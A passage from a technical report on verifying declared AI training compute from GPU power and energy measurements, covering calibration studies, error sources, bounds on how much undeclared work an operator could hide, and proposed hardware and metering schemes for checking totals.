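Net energy is the measured energy minus the energy the device would have used idling for the same time. Memory energy is the data moved to and from memory, in terabytes, times the energy per terabyte. Overhead is the extra power a running job draws regardless of its size. On the V100s, the formula also subtracts energy for traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between the two GPUs.

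In this example estimate with invented round numbers, a GPU runs a job for 1,000 seconds at an average of 250 W. It would draw 50 W if idle. The job moves 300 TB of data, which takes 100 joules (J) per terabyte, and the overhead is 20 W.

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| Measured energy, 250 W × 1,000 s | 250,000 J |
| Idle energy, 50 W × 1,000 s | −50,000 J |
| Memory energy, 300 TB × 100 J/TB | −30,000 J |
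| Overhead, 20 W × 1,000 s | −20,000 J |
| Left for arithmetic | 150,000 J |

At 3 J per trillion operations, the job performed 50,000 trillion operations, or 5×10^16.

An error in any constant causes an error in the estimate. If the true overhead were 30 W instead of 20 W, only 140,000 J would have gone into arithmetic, and the estimate would be 7% too high.

### Calibrating the constants

The researcher measured some of the inputs directly and fitted the rest to training jobs with known operation counts:

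| Input | Jetson Orin Nano | Two V100s |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Sensor on the supply shared by the GPU, CPU and a vision accelerator | Sensor on each GPU board, added together |
| Idle power | Median over 90 seconds of idling, 0.642 W | Measured while idle |
| Data moved | Share of time the memory controller was active, scaled using a test that moved a known number of bytes | Share of cycles the memory interface was active, times the maximum of 900 GB/s |
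| NVLink traffic | None | Byte counts from DCGM |
| Energy per terabyte, overhead, energy per operation | Fitted | Fitted, with a separate energy per terabyte for NVLink |

The known counts came from FlopCounterMode, PyTorch's counter based on tensor shapes. Each V100 held a full copy of the model and did the same work, so the researcher multiplied the count for one step on one GPU by the number of steps and by the number of GPUs, which was two.

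Overhead is the hardest constant to estimate. Nobody can measure it separately, because no GPU job is active while doing nothing, so the fit has to divide the energy between overhead and arithmetic.

The fitted energy per operation also includes energy spent on tile padding, because FlopCounterMode doesn't count the padding operations. If a new job has much more padding than the calibration jobs, the formula will overestimate its operations.

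The estimator also needs to know when a job starts and ends. Every 1.5 seconds, a background program checks GPU utilization, the share of time the GPU is running any kernel. It records a start after two readings in a row above 5% and an end after three below 5%. So even the version that estimates operations from power alone depends on utilization readings from the operator's machine. A verifier with only an external meter would have to find the start and end of each job from the power record.

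### Twenty-one workloads on a Jetson

The Jetson workloads trained small transformers on random tokens in FP32. The researcher varied the model's width, depth and number of attention heads, the text length, the batch size (the number of texts processed per step) and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights). Of 26 configurations, 21 kept the GPU active at least 80% of the time. The researcher discarded the other five because developers of large models would want to keep their GPUs busy.

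The researcher split the 21 workloads at random into 14 for calibration and 7 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. The mean absolute error on the test workloads was 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.8%. Overestimates and underestimates almost cancelled, leaving an average error of −0.4%.

The errors on single workloads are less reassuring, because in 59% of the splits at least one test workload had an error above 10%. A few difficult workloads could explain this. If the estimates for just two of the 21 workloads were always off by more than 10%, at least one of those two would be in the test set in 57% of splits. A verifier checking one large training run would not know whether it was a difficult one, and would have no other runs to average the error over.

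All the jobs ran back to back in one session, with a single measurement of idle power. The study therefore did not test whether the constants would still hold on another day, at another temperature or on another Jetson.

### Eighty-eight workloads on two V100s

The V100 study was closer to real training. Its two GPUs trained on different batches and averaged their weight updates over NVLink after every step, as GPUs in larger clusters often do. The workloads again used random tokens, but this time they ran in FP16. The models had 3 to 32 layers, each 512 to 2,048 numbers wide, and processed sequences of 128 to 4,096 tokens. Of 91 configurations, 88 passed the same 80% test, and the researcher ran each of them ten times.

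For each of 200 random splits, about two thirds of the configurations served for calibration and the rest for testing. All ten runs of a configuration stayed on the same side of the split, so the estimator never saw a test configuration during fitting. The study compared five versions:

| Estimator | Signals | Median absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
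| Linear | Power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Linear | Power | 12.9% |
| Neural network | All three, plus duration | 10.4% |
| Neural network correcting the power-only formula | All three, plus duration | 10.4% |

The median error was 12.9%, so half of the workloads had larger errors. With all three signals, many were off by more than 20%. Medians aren't directly comparable with the Jetson's 4.5%, which is a mean. A few large errors raise a mean more than a median, so the gap between the two devices may be wider than it looks.

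The network had only two layers of 32 units, but more than 1,200 adjustable weights. In each split it learned from roughly 590 runs of only 59 configurations. Its lower error on test configurations suggests that it did more than memorise the training runs. But the study compared all five versions on the same workloads, so the best version's error may be slightly too low. The network also used every signal, so its result does not show that a 10.4% error is achievable with a power meter alone.

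The study does not report how accurate an estimate based on time alone would have been, so it's unclear how much the power readings added. The researcher chose the number of steps so that every configuration trained for about the same time. A formula that ignored power and assumed a fixed rate of operations per second would therefore have had some accuracy too, especially since all the workloads kept the GPUs busy.

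When the researcher altered workloads to mislead the estimator, the strongest strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and the largest underestimate was 41%.

### Why extra signals hurt the linear fit

Adding an input to an ordinary least-squares fit can increase its error on new workloads, even though it can't worsen the fit on the calibration workloads. Dropping NVLink traffic left the median error at 15.1%, and dropping memory activity as well reduced it to 12.9%, so memory activity seems to have increased the error.

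One likely reason is that memory traffic and arithmetic rise together. A larger model needs more of both, so the fit has trouble telling which of them used the energy. The invented example shows the problem. Its job moved 6 TB for every 1,000 trillion operations and used 180,000 J on arithmetic and memory together. If every calibration job had the same ratio, all three of these pairs of constants would fit perfectly:

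| Energy per terabyte | Energy per trillion operations | Estimate for a new job with twice the memory traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 J | 3.6 J | 58,300 trillion (17% too high) |
| 100 J (true value) | 3.0 J | 50,000 trillion |
| 200 J | 2.4 J | 37,500 trillion (25% too low) |

The new job performs the same 50,000 trillion operations but moves 600 TB, so it uses 210,000 J. Ignoring memory gives a smaller error than assuming it uses twice its true energy. Real calibration jobs vary in their ratio of operations to data moved, but if their ratios are similar, a little noise can push the fitted constants far from their true values.

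Statisticians call this multicollinearity. *multiColl* (2019), which presents software for detecting it, describes the effects as unstable coefficients with inflated variances. Predictions are less affected if the inputs in new data are related to each other as they were in the data used for fitting. The V100 workloads mixed long and short texts with large and small batches, so this condition did not hold in places.

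NVLink traffic is also nearly proportional to operations when the number of tokens per step is fixed. After each step, the GPUs exchange an amount of data proportional to the number of parameters, N, while the step takes about 6N operations per token. NVLink traffic might work better as a direct predictor of the operation count than as an energy term to subtract.

Linear energy models for CPUs have the same problem. *Energy of Computing on Multicore CPUs* (2019) found models with negative fitted constants, which would mean that some activity gives energy back. Such a model can predict negative energy for a program that does a lot of that activity. *Data-Driven Power Modeling and Monitoring via Hardware Performance Counters Tracking* (2024) forces every constant to be zero or positive, and reports that this makes the fit more robust to correlated inputs. The V100 study does not give its fitted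 constants, so readers can't check whether any were implausible.

The memory signal was also crude because it records how often the memory interface was active, not how many bytes it moved. Multiplying it by the maximum bandwidth assumes that the interface transfers data at full speed whenever it is active. If the actual speed during active periods differs between workloads, the formula subtracts the wrong amount of energy.

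An extra term can help when it represents energy use that the other terms miss. *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine* (2026) added a fixed amount of energy for each call to a model of energy use on Apple chips. The median error in energy per operation fell from 56.6% to 13.7%, or to 16.5% when each class of workload was predicted from a fit to the other classes. The energy per call is easier to separate from the energy used for arithmetic because the number of calls can vary independently of the amount of arithmetic.

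### Power readings that barely follow the arithmetic

All of the workloads in the two studies were transformer training runs that kept the GPU busy. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) went outside that range in a much larger experiment, although they predicted power from utilization and not the reverse. They measured almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU, using three numeric formats and batch sizes from 1 to 128, and fitted a straight line between MFU and power for each type of GPU.

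| GPU | Mean error in predicted power | MFU at batch size 1 and 128 | Power at batch size 1 and 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 11.0% | 0.4% and 28.1% | 189 W and 307 W |
| L40 | 7.8% | 0.4% and 31.8% | 200 W and 315 W |
| L4 | 3.5% | 0.5% and 22.3% | 63 W and 70 W |
| Quadro RTX 5000 | 12.5% | 0.8% and 35.5% | 111 W and 201 W |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 12.5% | 0.3% and 14.9% | 97 W and 169 W |
| AMD MI210 | 13.7% | 1.2% and 44.3% | 72 W and 148 W |

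At batch size 1, the A100's MFU was about a seventieth of its MFU at batch size 128, but it still drew 62% as much power. Such small batches are memory-bound, so the GPU uses energy to move data but does little arithmetic. An estimator fitted only to busy training jobs would probably attribute much of that energy to arithmetic and overcount the operations.

Predicting operations from power is also harder than predicting power from operations. The L4 has the lowest error in the table, but its average power changes by only 7 W between the smallest and largest batches. Its 3.5% error, about 2.4 W, is a third of that range. On the A100, an 11% error at 307 W is 34 W. The fitted line rises by 4.49 W per percentage point of MFU, so 34 W corresponds to 7.5 points, or 27% of the actual MFU at batch size 128.

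Enskat and Wiesner reduced the error in predicted power to about 1% by fitting a separate line for each format and batch size on each GPU. By the same rough conversion, this would be a 2–3% error in the operation count on the A100. But they calculated the 1% on the same data they used for fitting. A verifier would also have to learn the format and batch size from the operator.

The 80% filter in the Jetson and V100 studies excluded many memory-bound cases. On the NVIDIA cards in the larger experiment, GPU utilization was only 40–55% at batch size 1. A GPU can pass the filter without its tensor cores being busy, because it also counts as active while copying data or exchanging it with other GPUs. On the MI210, GPU utilization was 100% at every batch size.

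### Workloads outside the calibration set

Both studies tested the formula on workloads from the same families as the calibration workloads. The results show that it interpolates between known transformer configurations, but not that it works for other kinds of jobs. Neither study tested inference, convolution or a mix of numeric formats.

Text generation, which the EU total can include, is often memory-bound, so estimating its operation count from power draw could give a large overestimate. Subtracting memory energy should help in principle, but that would require a reliable memory signal and calibration jobs that vary memory traffic and arithmetic separately.

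Convolutions could cause errors in either direction. For example, a Winograd kernel executes fewer operations than FlopCounterMode counts, so it may use less energy per counted operation than a matrix product. If the calibration set contained only transformers, the estimate for such a kernel could be too low.

Both studies avoided the question of numeric format by using one format per device. A single energy per operation cannot fit a job that uses both BF16 and FP8 unless operations in both formats use the same energy. Even a single format may not have one constant, because *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that energy per operation depends on how the chip executes the work. The Jetson result is also ambiguous because the study does not report whether the FP32 products ran as TF32 on tensor cores.

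Random tokens are a smaller concern for the operation count, because they need the same matrix products as real text. Communication between GPUs is a bigger concern, because a test on two GPUs in one machine is a poor guide to how much power thousands of GPUs use while exchanging data or waiting for each other. Enskat and Wiesner used only single GPUs and left the power used for communication to future work.

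### Refitting for each device

The researcher had to recalibrate the formula when moving from the Jetson to the V100s, as expected. Other measurements confirm that the constants are device-specific. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, each percentage point of MFU added 1.21 W on the MI210 and 4.49 W on the A100. Moving a byte of model weights took about twice as much energy on Apple's M4 chip as on the M5 Pro, according to *A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine*.

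A device's settings can matter as much as its model. Prashanthi and colleagues ran BERT Large on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful relative of the Orin Nano. At the default settings, a batch took 1.919 seconds at 62.2 W, or 119 J. With much lower clock speeds and fewer CPU cores, it took 16.677 seconds at 15.6 W, or 260 J. The operations were the same, but the energy more than doubled. Part of the increase is the extra idle energy used because the batch took longer, which the estimator would subtract. A verifier would still need to check that constants fitted at one setting hold at another.

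Even two GPUs of the same model can need different constants, because their power sensors differ. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, compared built-in sensors with an external meter. Most readings were within 5% of the true power, but the error was roughly proportional to the power and varied between cards without a clear pattern. The fitted constants correct for a proportional error if the same sensor supplies the calibration data and the later readings, but not if a verifier calibrates on one card and applies the constants to another. In the invented example, a sensor that read 5% too high would raise the estimate by 6.7%, because the memory and overhead terms would stay the same.

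Built-in sensors can also miss part of a job. The V100's sensor averages power over only 10 of every 20 milliseconds, and the V100 study read it twice per second, so its readings covered about 2% of the running time. Over a long, repetitive job, the errors from these gaps should average out unless the readings keep falling on the same part of each training step. The A100's sensor covers 25 of every 100 milliseconds. In tests with a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%.

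An external meter could avoid these gaps, and there is some evidence that it would show the same changes in power. Enskat and Wiesner compared built-in readings with the power of the whole machine for two of their GPUs and found an almost perfectly linear relationship (R² above 0.99). The rest of the machine added an offset that was constant only while the GPU's load was stable. A verifier who metered a whole machine would therefore need to fit new constants to the meter's readings, using jobs with known operation counts on the same hardware.

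## The range of operation counts that fits one energy reading

The power formula in the V100 study, *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, assumes that every operation on a given GPU uses the same amount of energy. This is a fair approximation for ordinary kernels. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed energy per operation to predict the energy use of tensor-core kernels on a B200, and the predictions were off by 5.9% on average and 25% at worst.

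An operator hiding work can choose formats, data and clock speeds that use unusually little energy. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much undeclared work such an operator could run before the energy reading exceeded what the declared work could have used. On an A100, the limit was 1.16 times the number of operations the GPU could have performed at full speed in its declared format. Extra checks and assumptions lowered the limit to 0.059 times that number.

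### What an operation costs

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, because each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EnergAIzer*, a tool for predicting GPU power, use the standard formula:

switching power = α × C × V² × f

C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Dividing by the number of operations per second gives

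energy per operation = α × C × V² ÷ operations per cycle

The frequency cancels because a faster clock speeds up the switching and the operations equally. Kimpson and colleagues regroup what remains into four factors, all of which the operator controls:

| Factor | Why it changes the energy | Highest energy ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric format | Longer numbers need more circuitry per operation | 13.5 |
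| Values in the matrices | Bits that stay the same use little energy | 1.88 |
| Data location | Main memory takes more energy to read than cache | 1.04 |
| Voltage squared | Each switch takes more energy at a higher voltage | About 1.5 (assumed) |

To measure the first three factors, they made an A100 repeatedly multiply 2,048 × 2,048 matrices and divided the energy used by the textbook operation count. They tested 60 combinations of five formats, two data locations and six kinds of values. For each factor, they held the other two fixed, divided the highest energy per operation by the lowest, and took the median of these ratios.

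INT8 with matrices full of zeros used the least energy, at 0.786 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per operation. FP32 with values chosen to flip as many bits as possible used the most, at 19.5 pJ. One joule could therefore have powered anywhere from 51 billion to 1.27 trillion operations. This 25-fold range is close to the product of the three measured factors, which is about 26.

Idle power accounts for part of the large difference in energy per operation between number formats. An A100 can perform at most 19.5 trillion FP32 operations per second outside its tensor cores, so an idle draw of 63 W adds at least 3 pJ to each one. It can perform many more INT8 operations per second, so the same idle draw adds much less energy to each.

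### Values, location and voltage

The six kinds of values ranged from zeros to a checkerboard of opposite bit patterns, which flips every input bit at each step. Ordinary random numbers used about as much energy as the checkerboard. Real training data is therefore probably near the high end of the energy range, and an operator would need unusual data, such as zeros, to reach the low end.

Other researchers have found effects of a similar size. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) changed only the values in an FP64 matrix product on an A100, and the GPU's power varied by up to 67%. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that the highest-power case also ran about 4% slower, which makes its energy per operation about 74% higher. It also describes 2024 experiments by Gregersen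 and colleagues in which changing the values changed an A100's power by almost 40%. They repeated some of the tests on an H100, a V100 and an RTX 6000.

Fetching data from main memory instead of cache raised the energy per operation by only about 4%, because the test kernel was compute-bound. In one version, the GPU reused a single set of matrices small enough for its 40 MB cache. In the other, it rotated through eight sets, so it had to fetch the data from main memory each time. Liu and colleagues found that moving data took 17.9% of the energy of a large matrix product on a B200, even though the movement caused no delay. A redesigned kernel cut this to 12.6%.

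The location of the data affects energy per operation far more in memory-bound work. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which presents an energy estimator for text generation, assumes that an H100 uses 0.52 pJ per 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ per bit read from main memory, or 93 pJ per byte. The matrix product X · W1 from the feed-forward block performs 2,340 operations per byte, so reading the data adds only 0.04 pJ per operation. A model generating text for one user at a time performs about one operation per byte, so each operation uses about 94 pJ, and the measured factor of 1.04 would be badly wrong for that workload.

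Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the voltage can vary by 10% in either direction, which gives a voltage factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5. Users cannot set a GPU's voltage directly, but they can change it by setting the clock speed, as *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains. The cluster that Kimpson and colleagues used did not let them control the clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz throughout the 60 tests. The true factor depends on the range of clock speeds. Liu and colleagues found that voltage barely changes at low clock speeds but rises steeply near the maximum.

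Different operation counts can also produce the same reading even when nobody is trying to deceive. Large matrix products often push a GPU to its power limit, about 1,000 W on a B200. At that limit, Liu and colleagues' kernel used 5.6% less energy per product and ran 5.2% faster than the best kernel in NVIDIA's library. Over an hour, a meter would record about the same energy for both kernels, although one had completed 5.2% more products.

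### Spare energy

Suppose the verifier has an accurate meter that the operator cannot tamper with. The verifier also knows, from some other check, that the declared work ran in its declared format. The operator controls everything else. Kimpson and colleagues define β as

β = largest number of undeclared operations the reading cannot exclude ÷ declared-format capacity

Declared-format capacity is the number of operations the GPU could perform in the same time at its peak rate for the declared format. A β of 1 means the operator could hide that many operations.

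Undeclared work can only add energy, so the verifier has grounds for suspicion only if the reading is higher than the declared work could explain. An operator can stay below that level by running the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the difference on undeclared work. How much they can hide depends on three measurements:

- Energy of declared work. An FP16 operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ, so each declared operation can free up to 1.09 pJ.
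- Idle power. The A100 drew between 62.9 W before any program had loaded and 96.2 W just after a heavy kernel. Allowing for a 5% meter error at each end widens the difference to 41.2 W.
- Energy of undeclared work. Each extra INT8 operation cost at least 0.51 pJ.

To measure the energy used by INT8 operations on zeros, the researchers ran ten-second tests. In each, the GPU did the same FP16 work, then a varying number of INT8 products on zeros, and idled for the remaining time. Energy rose almost linearly, by 0.53 pJ per added operation. The researchers used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, to avoid underestimating how much computation an operator could hide.

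The same kind of INT8 work used 0.786 pJ in the earlier test because that figure includes a share of idle power. The GPU uses idle power whether or not the operator adds hidden work, so only the extra 0.51 pJ draws on the spare energy. The FP16 figures also include idle power, but subtracting one from the other largely cancels it.

This calculation assumes only that every undeclared operation adds at least 0.51 pJ, however the GPU executes it. Power doesn't have to follow one straight line for all workloads.

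### Two limits on hidden work

Let u be the declared utilization, the share of the GPU's FP16 capacity that the declared work uses. The A100's FP16 peak is 312 trillion operations per second, so 41.2 W of idle power is worth 41.2 ÷ 312, or 0.132 pJ, for each operation of capacity. The spare energy then allows

energy limit = (1.09 × u + 0.132) ÷ 0.51 = 2.14 × u + 0.26

The undeclared work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The A100's INT8 peak is 624 trillion operations per second, twice its FP16 peak, which gives

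capacity limit = 2 × (1 − u)

β is the smaller of the two:

| Declared utilization | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.79 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

More declared work provides more spare energy but leaves less time. The worst case for the verifier is where the limits meet:

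2.14 × u + 0.26 = 2 − 2 × u

This gives u = 1.74 ÷ 4.14, or 0.42, and β = 2 × 0.58, or 1.16.

The same calculation can be done in watts. At 42% utilization, the GPU performs 131 trillion declared operations per second. These use 287 W at the highest FP16 energy per operation and 144 W at the lowest, a difference of 143 W. Adding 41 W of idle power gives 184 W of spare power, enough for 361 trillion undeclared operations per second at 0.51 pJ each, or nearly three times the declared rate.

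Above 42% utilization, the energy reading doesn't rule out any operation count that the GPU is fast enough to reach. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30–50%, so many large training runs are near this point. For a run at 50%, a verifier with only a power meter and the declared format would learn no more about the maximum hidden work than from the chip's specifications.

The worst case uses INT8, which performs integer operations rather than FLOP, so whether they count towards a threshold depends on the rule. The now-revoked US Executive Order 14110 counted integer and floating-point operations together. If the undeclared work must run in FP16, each operation costs at least 0.76 pJ and the capacity ratio falls from 2 to 1. β is then 0.66, at a declared utilization of 34%, and the declared and undeclared work together fill the GPU. Kimpson and colleagues think the FP16 case fits undeclared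 frontier training better, because they do not consider INT8 viable for pretraining frontier models.

### An upper bound

The figure of 1.16 assumes that the operator can achieve the lowest idle power and the lowest energy per operation for both declared and undeclared work at the same time. No one has shown that a single schedule can do this. The lowest idle reading came from a GPU with no program loaded, so it does not apply to a GPU running two jobs.

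The work of both kinds that uses the least energy also consists of multiplying zeros. Training on zeros would not produce a useful model, whether the run was declared or hidden. If the declared run used ordinary data at a normal clock speed, its energy would be near the top of the FP16 range and most of the spare energy would disappear. But a verifier could not confirm this from the energy reading alone, because it does not show which values the GPU multiplied.

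The capacity limit is also generous because it uses published peak rates. The kernels in the experiments reached only 247 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 308 trillion in INT8. With these rates, β measured against the lower capacity falls to 0.91. Published peaks are still the safer choice for a verifier, because a skilled operator could write faster kernels. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that tensor-core instructions on an A100 exceeded 95% of the theoretical peak.

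In a test on a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the declared-format capacity without exceeding the energy allowed for the declared work.

### What each added check narrows

A verifier can lower β by narrowing one of the terms in the energy limit. Each row of the table adds one check or assumption to those in the rows above. The last column shows the ratio of hidden to declared work that the formula gives for a GPU at 40% declared utilization.

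| What the verifier knows or assumes | Term it changes | β | Hidden work relative to declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared format | – | 1.16 | 278% |
| Energy of the declared work, from running it again | Spread in declared energy falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 | 75% |
| Undeclared work resembles a tested transformer block | Lowest undeclared energy rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 | 15% |
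| The GPU had a program and its data loaded throughout | Idle range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 | 12% |

Rerunning the declared work prevents the operator from claiming that low-energy work used a lot of energy. The remaining 0.05 pJ is an assumed difference between the verifier's GPU and the operator's. It is plausible for GPUs of the same model, since the energy measurements agreed to within 2–3% on three other A100s. With a difference of 0.2 pJ, which Kimpson and colleagues suggest for hardware from different vendors, β would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

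This check works only if the verifier also knows the clock speed of the original run. Otherwise the voltage is uncertain, so the energy of the declared work could differ by a factor of about 1.5, and β stays near 1. A power meter does not record clock speed. The verifier could get it from tamper-proof readings on the chip, a rule that fixes the clock, or an antenna that picks up the chip's radio emissions, but none of these is ready to use.

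The assumption in the next row makes the largest proportional difference, and it concerns work the verifier cannot observe. Kimpson and colleagues took one block of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, converted its main matrix products to INT8 and ran it on real text. The block used 2.54 pJ per operation in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in another. For their calculation, they took 2.53 pJ, the lower end of the uncertainty range for the first configuration.

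That may be too high for hidden training. In the earlier test, a plain FP16 matrix product used at most 2.19 pJ per operation, including about 0.39 pJ from idle power. If large products of this kind made up most of the hidden work, each operation could use around 1.8 pJ. With that figure and a capacity ratio of 1 for FP16, β is about 0.10 instead of 0.071. The block also ran only a forward pass, so its energy is weak evidence for how much the backward pass or the weight updates would use.

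The last row excludes the idle power of a GPU with nothing loaded, which raises the lowest idle reading from 62.9 to 73.4 W. Idle power accounts for about 70% of the remaining β of 0.059. If the verifier had a trusted direct reading of idle power, with only the 5% meter error left, β would fall to 0.030.

At 40% utilization, the hidden work could be almost three times the declared work if the only checks were the meter and the declared format. With every check in place, it would be well below the Commission's 30% margin, and most of that reduction comes from information that a power meter cannot provide.

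### One GPU at a time, read by its own sensor

All the measurements come from one type of A100 on one cluster, and the numbers will differ on other chips. On a GB200, the 4-bit NVFP4 format has four times the peak rate of BF16, so an operator who declared BF16 work and hid NVFP4 work would have a capacity ratio of 4 instead of 2. β could be higher there, but calculating it would require new energy measurements.

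The energy readings came from the GPU's own counter, while the calculation assumes an external meter. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so Kimpson and colleagues took the 5% error from much older chips. In Enskat and Wiesner's tests, an external meter closely followed the built-in readings. *Processing Energy Modeling for Neural Network Based Image Compression* (2023) also reports close agreement, with a correlation of 0.9986 apart from an offset for the rest of the machine.

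In a data centre, that offset would also include cooling and power-supply losses, and it might not stay constant. The strictest version of the bound is the most sensitive to the uncertainty an external meter adds. Another 10 W of uncertainty per GPU would raise its value from 0.059 to 0.071, but would raise the β of 1.16 only to 1.19.

Even the 1.16 could be too low, because the tests did not control the clock. An operator could lower the clock, and with it the voltage, so that both declared and undeclared operations use less energy than any in the tests. Slower clocks would also reduce the number of operations the GPU could complete, so the net effect is unclear without measurements. The test kernel was also compute-bound, and declared work that reads more data could have a much wider range of energy per operation.

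The calculation also uses only total energy. Changes in power over time may show what kind of work a GPU is doing, as Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found with an external current probe on one H200. That method does not count operations. β has no equivalent yet for many GPUs on one meter. Each GPU has its own capacity limit, and the operator can choose how to divide the declared work among them.

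## From device readings to a declared total

A counter reading, kernel timeline or power measurement covers one GPU or one server, but an operator declares a total for a whole training run. To check that total, a verifier has to complete five steps:

1. Trust the readings, or protect them from interference.
2. Cover every device that could have worked on the run.
3. Work out which operations belonged to the run.
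4. Convert executed operations to model operations.
5. Compare the result with the declaration, allowing for error.

Researchers have proposed methods for every step, but most are still designs. Baker and colleagues note that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or stress-tested.

### Measuring every device

More detailed power measurements need more equipment. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while precise readings for each chip may require a redesigned server with a sensor between the chip and its power supply. A compromise is to meter the power unit that feeds each server. With eight GPUs per server, the example cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 1,250 meters. Each meter would also record the energy used by CPUs and network chips, which the verifier would have to estimate and subtract.

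To protect the readings, the verifier could put the meters in tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would read them on site under the operator's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. They would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. In return, the operator could take apart a random sample of meters to check that they only measure power.

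Adding up thousands of readings reduces the percentage error from independent mistakes, but not from shared ones. If 10,000 sensors have independent errors of 5%, the error in their sum is 5% ÷ √10,000, or 0.05%. But if the verifier uses the same wrong energy per operation for every GPU, the total is off by the same percentage as each GPU's estimate. At the scale of a cluster, calibration therefore matters much more than sensor noise.

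A verifier may be able to put an upper limit on compute without counting operations on every chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Large training runs constantly exchange data across thousands of chips, whereas a small group can generate text with little outside communication. A group of 128 H100s running at its full 16-bit peak for a year would perform 4.0×10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold. If the limit reliably prevents such groups from working together, the verifier can show, without a counter or power meter, that each one stayed below the threshold.

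Scher and Thiergart think operators could set up these limits with existing technology, but the limits might also block image and video generation, which moves more data. Better methods for training across slow connections could make the limits ineffective.

### Which run the operations belong to

A correct total for a cluster does not give the total for any one run. Suppose an operator's log assigns 80% of the operations to inference and 20% to training. If all the operations actually went into one training run, that run used five times the compute the log shows for training.

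A verifier can start with the operator's own records. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry that holds everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, settings, random seeds and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which trusted software on the chips would issue a signed certificate for each workload, stating the GPU-hours it used. If the verifier knows the cluster's total GPU-hours, the operator can account for all of them only by handing over every certificate.

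A more ambitious proposal attaches the operation count to the data itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, openly designed processor that checks how the chip is used. Such a device could certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number.

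Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how the count would work across many chips. The second processor sits on the chip's connection to the rest of the cluster, so all data passes through it:

1. The operator switches each chip off and on to clear its memory. Its processor then creates a new session number and sets the operation count to zero.
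2. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor attaches its full log, which lists the operations of every chip that could have influenced the data.
3. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.
4. When data leaves the cluster, the processor attaches a signed certificate with the log.

The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. Separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B give the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log would take about 280 kilobytes for 10,000 chips and 28 megabytes for a million.

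Data from outside the cluster could contain the results of earlier computation. The processor would therefore log a hash of that data, and an auditor would have to confirm where it came from. This would help count the compute used to produce private training data toward the EU total.

The logged total still doesn't fully match the one the EU rules require. A chip's count covers all its work since it was switched on, including recomputation and any tests of the model, which providers may leave out of the EU total. But if a chip generates practice answers and the operator discards them all, the chip sends no data, so the log omits work that the EU total includes.

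The design also assumes that each processor can already count the operations on its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, reading the kernel code or estimating from power, so the count would have the errors of whichever method the processor used.

In April 2025 this was a design with a research plan. Petrie and Aarne estimated that a major project would cost $10–100 million and could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing hardware. They also mention that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing software to record how a model was trained. This software relies on security features already built into processors, so it needs no new hardware but offers less protection.

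### A declared 10^25 and an executed 1.5×10^25

Even a perfect hardware count can be well above an honest declaration. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips executed 1.5×10^25 FLOP due to a lot of recomputation. The verifier has to explain the difference of 5×10^24 FLOP, since undeclared work could produce the same gap.

Recomputation alone may not be enough. Repeating the whole forward pass once brings the total to only 1.33×10^25. Suppose the model has layers 4,096 numbers wide and trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, and that tile padding adds 3%. The verifier could then explain most of the gap:

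| Part of the executed total | Operations |
|---|---|
| Declared model operations | 1.00×10^25 |
| Whole forward pass, repeated once | 3.3×10^24 |
| Extra matrix product in fused attention kernels | 2.4×10^23 |
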